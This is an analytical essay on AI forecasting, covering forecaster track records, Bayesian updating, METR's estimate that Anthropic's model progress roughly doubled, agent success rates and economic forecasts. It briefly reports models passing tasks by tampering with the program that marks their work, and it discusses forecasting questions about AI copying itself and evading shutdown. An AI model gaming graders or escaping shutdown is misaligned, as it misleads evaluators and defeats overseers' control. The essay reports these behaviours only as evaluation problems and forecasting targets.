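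The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give non-experts real help with these weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

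Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The SWE-bench ranges contained it 87% of the time, but the revenue ranges did only 58% of the time, so forecasters were overconfident about revenue, the effect they were worst at predicting.

Epoch AI found that forecasters' accuracy gave no reason to prefer one view of the long run over another. It compared people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five tests, where higher scores are better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap between the averages at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. Hardly any real sceptics took part, so the results are weak evidence about them.

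Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. By November 2026 she was working at METR, and Mother Jones quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Her result is a good reason to take her seriously about next year's test scores, but a much weaker reason to believe her about what happens when AI systems improve themselves, since no question covered that.

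People who expect slower progress need the same check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records on general questions). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked its panel when AGI would arrive and how METR's time horizon would change in the near term. If the time horizon reached a panellist's end-of-year forecast as early as May, that would suggest the panellist had underestimated how fast AI is improving. It would be weaker evidence against a late date for AGI, because the panellist could argue that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs.

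### When rivals make the same predictions

Ege Erdil doubts that AI will automate everything soon, but not because he expects low test scores. Epoch AI finds that he and Lifland differ mainly over how well such scores indicate AI's ability to do real work, so high scores in 2025 could not settle their disagreement. The same problem had come up at the July 2025 workshop, which found no strong disagreements about the near term.

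Second Thoughts first said that the two views would make the same predictions until strong AGI arrived. After Lifland objected, this was changed to say that they would not differ "much". Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but he worries that people will ignore it because none of it will be obvious. On his own team, for example, he and Kokotajlo have seen the same results for years, but a commenter pointed out in August 2026 that their dates for AI that matches the best human experts had not moved closer together. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

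The Forecasting Research Institute has measured how much early results could narrow disagreements about AI risk. Its earlier tournament on existential risks had found large disagreements between specialists and general forecasters, so in April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

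At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not due to misunderstanding.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. One strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but a demonstration would make them more worried. If no such ability appeared by 2030, the worried group would become a little less worried.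 Neither side expected to change its views much because of near-term economic effects or progress in many AI abilities, though people argue about these constantly.

The two groups disagreed more about AI's consequences than about its progress. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. By 2030 a group could have an excellent record of forecasting what AI systems can do without having made any testable forecast about the consequences the groups disagree on.

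### Finding a discriminating question

If two groups agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on a later claim. Suppose both give the event a 50% chance. The worried group would raise its probability for the later claim from 20% to 25% if the event happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't, while the sceptics would stay near zero. The gap would be equally likely to grow or shrink by five points, so on average it would stay the same. A useful question is therefore one that the groups already answer differently.

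One way to find such questions is to work backwards from the disputed event. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making the prediction but asks for more precision and for predictions about the time before then. The post defines the claim precisely enough that it can turn out false, considers what would have to happen along the way for it to be likely, and puts its chance at about 6%. Each of those steps is a candidate question, and the most useful are the ones the doubters think are unlikely.

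Next, both sides should write down a probability for each candidate before anyone knows the answer. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A ratio above 1 favours the fast forecast over its rival.

| Candidate question | Fast forecast | Rival | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system set a new record on a coding test within six months? | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
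| Will AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects within a year? | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Will an AI system copy itself and evade shutdown for a month within a year? | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.95 |

The coding record will almost certainly come, but it will hardly change anyone's mind. An AI system that escaped for a month would change many minds, but even believers in the fast forecast don't expect that within the year, so we would learn almost nothing if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest watching for such unlikely but informative events separately, as "red and green flags". The question about research projects is the best of the three for a planned test because either answer should noticeably change people's views.

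The question must also resolve while there is still time to make a useful decision, and somebody other than the forecasters should judge it. One question may not be enough for both sides. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems.

### How far should a result move us?

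Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a forecast after a result. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that the fast forecast is right and an 80% chance that its rival is. AI systems then beat researchers at month-long projects, which had a probability of 70% under the fast forecast and 35% under the rival:

P(fast | result) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.14 / 0.42 ≈ 33%

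The result was twice as probable under the fast forecast, but that forecast is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI systems had failed, the forecast's probability would have dropped to about 10% (0.06 / 0.58).

The calculation is easier with odds, because each result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The first result doubles them to 2 to 4, or 33%. A second result with the same ratio, from an independent source, doubles them again to 4 to 4, or 50%.

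The second doubling is correct only if the second result was still twice as probable under the fast forecast once the first was known. Suppose the second result is a high score on a similar research test. After the first success, its probability might be 90% under the fast forecast and 85% under the rival one. The ratio is then only 1.06, so the chance that the fast forecast is right rises from 33% to about 35%. Counting the same success twice would have raised it to 50%.

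Related AI forecasts are easy to mistake for independent evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in its review tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability, so five good predictions are not five separate successes. Similarly, the roughly 47 people whose revenue ranges missed the result were all surprised by the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't say how participants would react to several results at once, because they didn't know how closely the answers to their questions were linked.

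In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI systems. It used three methods, which extended the trends in time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The dates were similar, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because he saw the methods as independent. But better AI systems push up all three measures, and the same people chose the numbers for each method. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple version before he chose some of his numbers. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the dates, but weaker evidence than agreement among three teams would be.

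Misses should count as well, because someone who raises a probability after each success has to lower it after each failure. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past predictive failures are "not what is important", and that what happens next is. A bad record doesn't make AI any safer, but nobody can check in advance what will happen next.

### Asking for the update in advance

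After a surprising result, people can always find a reason why it doesn't matter. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters made conditional forecasts beforehand. They first gave the probability of a later event, then its probability if a certain early result appeared.

The later event was a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both added computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

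| Early result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 20% | 8% |
| AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

That one result would shrink the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, compared with barely more than 1 for the experts. Both groups agreed that scores above human level on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would be weak evidence, because many already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

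The survey then asked about disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and other extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed small. Superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would make such events unlikely.

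The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive. People may also react differently to a real result than they said they would. Still, others can hold the participants to their answers. If AI systems beat researchers at month-long projects and the superforecasters keep their forecast at 8%, they will have to explain why. AI success on those projects would barely narrow the two groups' disagreement about whether faster AI progress leads to disaster.

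## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 depend on AI making AI research faster. *AI 2027* has better algorithms raising the overall pace of AI progress to about 2.5 times normal from March 2027, 5.5 times from June and 25.5 times from September. Between March and December, its fictional company would make about ten and a half years of ordinary progress (3 × 2.5 + 3 × 5.5 + 4 × 25.5 = 126 months), which would take until 2037 without the speed-up.

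Much better evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research appeared in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks that researchers spent inside the company, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the same month, data on everyday research work at OpenAI showed AI agents failing at most tasks that take a person a few hours. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about how fast a company's models improve and the second is about how often agents complete individual tasks.

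### How AI can write most of the code and change little

AI can do a large share of a company's work without making its progress much faster. The table shows how this could happen at a company where AI writes 90% of the code. All the assumptions are invented for illustration.

| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI makes it five times as fast | 5 |
| Researchers' work as a whole | Coding used to take 40% of their time | 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47 |
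| Progress in algorithms | Researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally | √1.47 = 1.21 |
| AI progress as a whole | Half of it comes from algorithms | 0.5 × 1.21 + 0.5 = 1.11 |

The square root comes from a formula economists often use, in which research output doubles if researchers' work and computing power both double, but rises by only about 41% if just one of them does. Experiments need computer time, which faster programmers don't create, so progress at this company is 11% faster even though AI writes nine-tenths of the code.

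The same calculation shows why Lifland and colleagues think that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On these assumptions, overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast only if algorithms improved 2.4 times as fast, which would require researchers to get 5.8 times as much done.

Bottlenecks may be less strict than this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. According to a discussion of an analysis by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, code output could at most double if researchers used to spend half their time on other work and extra code was useless until that work caught up. Kwa infers from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

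His inference relies on the doubtful assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The Decoder reported that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce code of very little value with little effort.

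Employees' own estimates vary even more. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Its author thought this very unlikely. By October, in informal polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees put the gain from their best internal model at about 12 times on average.

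METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in May, citing small samples, coarse questions and the way the company framed them. OpenAI asked a better question: how much of their team's headcount would employees give up for three months to keep their coding agents? It reported a median answer of 40% among 101 research employees. If a team does as well with agents and 60% of its people as it did with everyone and no agents, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done (1/0.6). In the calculation above, that would make overall progress about 15% faster. The choice is still hypothetical, but it makes people compare the value of AI with something they know well.

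### What METR found at Anthropic

METR avoided relying on such answers by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

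METR's researchers also studied Anthropic's internal records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists them from METR's report: benchmark scores of unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

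METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
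| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

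The scores of three unreleased Anthropic models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump when Mythos appeared. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training these additional models between July and October. Outsiders who saw only public models could explain the record as a single jump.

The lower figure of 1.4 deserves more attention than it has received. METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. There is also a hint of a smaller change at OpenAI, where researchers use agents heavily. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that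 Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and models, but the gap would probably be larger if agents had doubled the pace at any company that used them heavily.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thought AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but said this judgement was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

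Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might have scored highly because of an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. This rival explanation now looks weak, because METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of the gain came from AI. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors, which is easier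 than leading.

Outsiders can't settle this, because METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

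His reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would help any competitor. But the redactions leave the public with the weakest part of the case. Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but most of the evidence about the cause is in the records that Anthropic removed. Outsiders therefore can't verify METR's figure of 80%, which is an expert opinion. The result still carries some weight because it surprised METR's researchers. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, since research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on computing power as well as people.

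The uncertainty also affects Anthropic's trigger, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In August the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a speed-up above two "plausible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

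### From METR's estimate to a new forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after METR's report. To compare METR's result with *AI 2027*, they first had to separate AI's contribution from everything else. They estimated that AI alone made the pace 1.7 times as fast. Splitting METR's doubling into two factors that multiply to 2 gives about the same number. With 80% of the acceleration due to AI, AI's factor is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and the factor for all other causes is 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

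Small changes in METR's two judgements make a large difference to the estimated speedup from AI. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times what it was, rather than double, the same method gives a speedup from AI of 1.23 times. If the pace has tripled, the speedup from AI is 2.4 times. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speedup from AI is 1.41 times.

Lifland and colleagues think the 1.7-fold speedup from AI is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which would put the same speedup around April 2027 in the scenario. The scenario's published figures suggest a shorter lead. A 1.7-fold overall pace corresponds to algorithms improving 2.4 times as fast as normal. The scenario has them improving 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 4 times as fast in March 2027, so it must pass 2.4 before March, at most four months after November 2026 and possibly before November. The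 lead depends on how one converts overall pace into algorithmic progress, and it is too uncertain to support a forecast by itself.

In August the same team had graded events at 75% of the scenario's pace. That is consistent with its new claim, because the grade reflects progress since April 2025, while the 1.7 is an estimate of the current speed. At 75%, the first sixteen months after publication brought twelve months of the scenario's events. The world could be four months behind the scenario and still be moving faster than the scenario's pace for November. The grade also averaged many measures besides AI R&D acceleration. If the new estimate is right, the other measures should begin to catch up within months.

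Based on this estimate, Lifland and his co-authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also ran their model with a second condition, that AI progress was 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. This gave later dates than the November figure alone, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of their runs. The new forecast therefore relies heavily on one difficult measurement from one company.

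### Why time horizons can't settle it

METR's time horizon used to be the usual way to check such a claim. METR records how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of known length, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success P to the length of the task t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those values imply a b of about 0.58, a curve so shallow that a small change in success rates moves the horizon a long way.

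METR can find where the curve crosses 50% only if it has tasks that the system often fails. The best systems now succeed at most of its tasks, and adding harder ones is slow because somebody has to establish how long each takes a person. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026. By May, METR was calling any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

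Cheating makes the problem worse, because a system can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

The shallow curve explains how the gap can be so large. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same slope b as Claude Opus 4.5, an 11-hour horizon would mean that it succeeds at 45% of 16-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon would mean that it succeeds at 84% of them. Counting cheated attempts as successes would produce that difference if the model passed about 40% of its attempts by cheating. Neither horizon is clearly right, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, but METR can't tell which. At one doubling every four months, going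 from 11 hours to 270 takes about a year and a half, so the choice of scoring rule matters as much as many of the disagreements about dates.

### What agents do on real research work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts the fast forecasts, prefers data from inside AI companies. OpenAI has published how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths without help, and Google has released similar data for a single period. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

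These horizons are far shorter than the ones forecasters use. A common method estimates the 80% horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam finds its estimates 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The trajectory in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap, but not all of it, arises because METR times people who are generally skilled, while an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times faster.

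The growth rate matters more than the level, since a steady trend would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updated its data on agents through October. The first two rows below are its figures. The last two are rough estimates from drawing METR's curve through those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
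|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the trend on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam bases his conclusion about slow growth on the 80% horizon, so he is right about reliable work, but the same data show rapid progress on work that agents complete about half the time. The 80% horizon is also less certain, because estimating it means extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table.

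The difference is probably because agents often fail at some kinds of work, however short the task. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The data would understate the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to delegate only suitable work.

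Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can check their work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking. If the researcher redoes every failure, the average time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. If instructions and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.12 hours, which is slower than working without the agent. Checking may take that long for some work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

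Naam's data and METR's estimate can both be right if AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly in this way, and it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Naam's analysis is strong evidence against the idea that agents already work like independent researchers, but weaker evidence against a doubling of progress, because people and agents could produce that together.

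Open-ended research is harder than the tasks in OpenAI's data, since the researcher has to decide what to try and when a result is convincing. OpenAI says its researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The researchers are giving opinions rather than measurements, and may overrate their own contribution.

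The researchers also said people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialists in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on some ideas, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

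### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain, like that from any good new tool, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Forecasts of the fastest progress depend on the second outcome. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper for METR that models how AI might accelerate AI research, including whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

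Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement needs more research than the last because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power is not a limit, and every doubling in the quality of algorithms doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

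The feedback is weaker than in this example while people still do part of the research. If better algorithms make research only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling takes almost 13 months even in the favourable case. A company can therefore see a real speed-up today without being near the point where the process sustains itself. It could also be closer to that point than it looks, because the feedback strengthens as AI takes over the remaining work.

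METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns, which favours the fast forecasts. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Some of the simple models in Lifland and colleagues' update also rely on an assumption about whether progress can keep accelerating. One, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

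### What would settle the question

The quickest improvement would be to let someone independent read what Anthropic removed, since the evidence already exists and McCandlish's worry about competitors doesn't apply to readers bound to secrecy. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the removed material. Government experts could then check whether METR's figure of 80% follows from the records, even if the public couldn't. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, but the company would still decide what others see.

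Repeating METR's estimate would also make it more useful. A second measurement in mid-2027 would show whether the pace had kept rising, as Lifland and colleagues expect, or had settled at its new level. If the fast forecast gave a 60% chance that the estimate would reach three times the old pace, and the rival forecast gave 15%, either result would help show which forecast was better. The forecasters would have to agree in advance on how to treat deliberate slowdowns, such as the one Anthropic announced in November, because pausing training also slows a company's progress.

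Repeated measurement now looks feasible at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR would need the same access at OpenAI and Google to compare the companies fairly. If the pace of research doubled at one company, the cause could be hiring or catching up with competitors. Similar jumps at several companies, each soon after its staff began using much better agents, would be hard to explain without AI.

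Controlled trials could test more directly whether AI is speeding up research. Researchers would use the newest models on some projects and year-old models on others, chosen at random. The comparison would be with older models because few researchers would now agree to work without AI. Judges who didn't know which model a team had used would rate the results, and the recorded time would include checking and repairing the agents' work. Repeating the trial with twice the computing power for experiments would show how much limited computing power slows research, which the calculation at the start of this section had to assume. Such a trial would slow down a company in a race, because half its projects would use weaker models.

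A shared record of training progress would cost less. OpenAI, which wants AI companies to disclose signs that AI is speeding up its own development, has already proposed sharing perplexity figures. The figures would be comparable only if companies measured perplexity on the same text and none of them had trained on it. Companies would also have to report their computing power and research staff. If models improved faster while computing power and staff grew at their usual rates, AI would be the most likely cause, and outsiders could see the speedup without learning how any company trains its models.

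## Are jobs, output and markets changing as fast as forecast?

Faster AI research affects most people only when it changes their jobs, their pay or the growth of the economy. Forecasts of those changes differ by orders of magnitude. Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests the economy could be growing by 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes his forecast among its scenarios. A few quarters of ordinary statistics would show whether growth had reached 30%, but forecasts between these two extremes are much harder to tell apart.

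### Forecasts with numbers attached

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts precise enough to test. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They first forecast how they expected the US economy to turn out in 2030 and 2050, then how it would turn out under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

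In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, even if firms aren't using it yet.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters leaned slightly more towards slow progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were as follows:

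| Measure | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, average of 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour of work | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% (October 2026) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

The median forecast for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 61.5% in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one (the paper's chart shows 59.1%). The rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

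Even in the rapid scenario, AI experts and superforecasters expected growth of only 3.7% a year to 2029. This is partly because the scenario describes AI at the end of the period, while the growth figure averages the years before. But economists forecast only 3.5% a year even for 2045–49, citing reasons such as slow diffusion, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey and 147 finished it, so people with an unusual interest in AI may be overrepresented. They also showed participants long charts of past data, which may have drawn their forecasts towards the historical average.

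Karger and colleagues found that economists' GDP forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because economists disagree about what would happen within a given AI scenario. That disagreement made up 16.1% of the variance in the forecasts, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is made up 0.3%. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Cunningham, who helped to organise the economists' letter, has argued instead that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Two economists may have pictured different AI systems when they read "rapid", which would inflate the 16.1% figure, though probably not by enough to explain a fiftyfold gap. If the finding is right, only economic data can settle what economists disagree about, and better tests of AI systems will do little to help.

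### How soon could the data tell the paths apart?

The participation rate was 62.0% in February 2026, when the survey ended. If the slow and rapid paths both start there and diverge steadily until they are 2.2 percentage points apart four years later, the gap widens by 0.55 points a year.

The rate comes from a monthly survey of US households, so it contains sampling error. A rough figure for one month's standard error is 0.15 points. A change between two distant months then has a standard error of about 0.21 points (0.15 × √2). To keep both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss at 5%, the gap has to be about 3.3 standard errors wide:

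months needed = 12 × (3.3 × 0.21) / 0.55 ≈ 15

Ageing makes the wait longer because nobody knows exactly how far participation would fall without AI. It lowers participation on both paths, so it doesn't change the gap between them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects participation to average 62.4% over 2025–29, which implies about 62.2% at the start of 2030 if the decline is steady. That is 0.7 points above the economists' slow path, so someone who used the CBO's baseline could mistake 0.7 points of ageing for an effect of AI. In the second column of results below, the gap must exceed this growing margin as well as the sampling error.

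| How the gap grows | Sampling error only | With a margin for ageing |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each year | 15 months (May 2027) | 22 months (December 2027) |
| Doubling every year | 28 months (June 2028) | 38 months (April 2029) |

Doubling is the more realistic assumption, because the rapid scenario's AI systems arrive late in the period. Researchers would then get a clear answer from participation only about a year before 2030. They could get one sooner by holding the population's age mix constant, or by looking only at people aged 25 to 54, though the smaller sample would be noisier.

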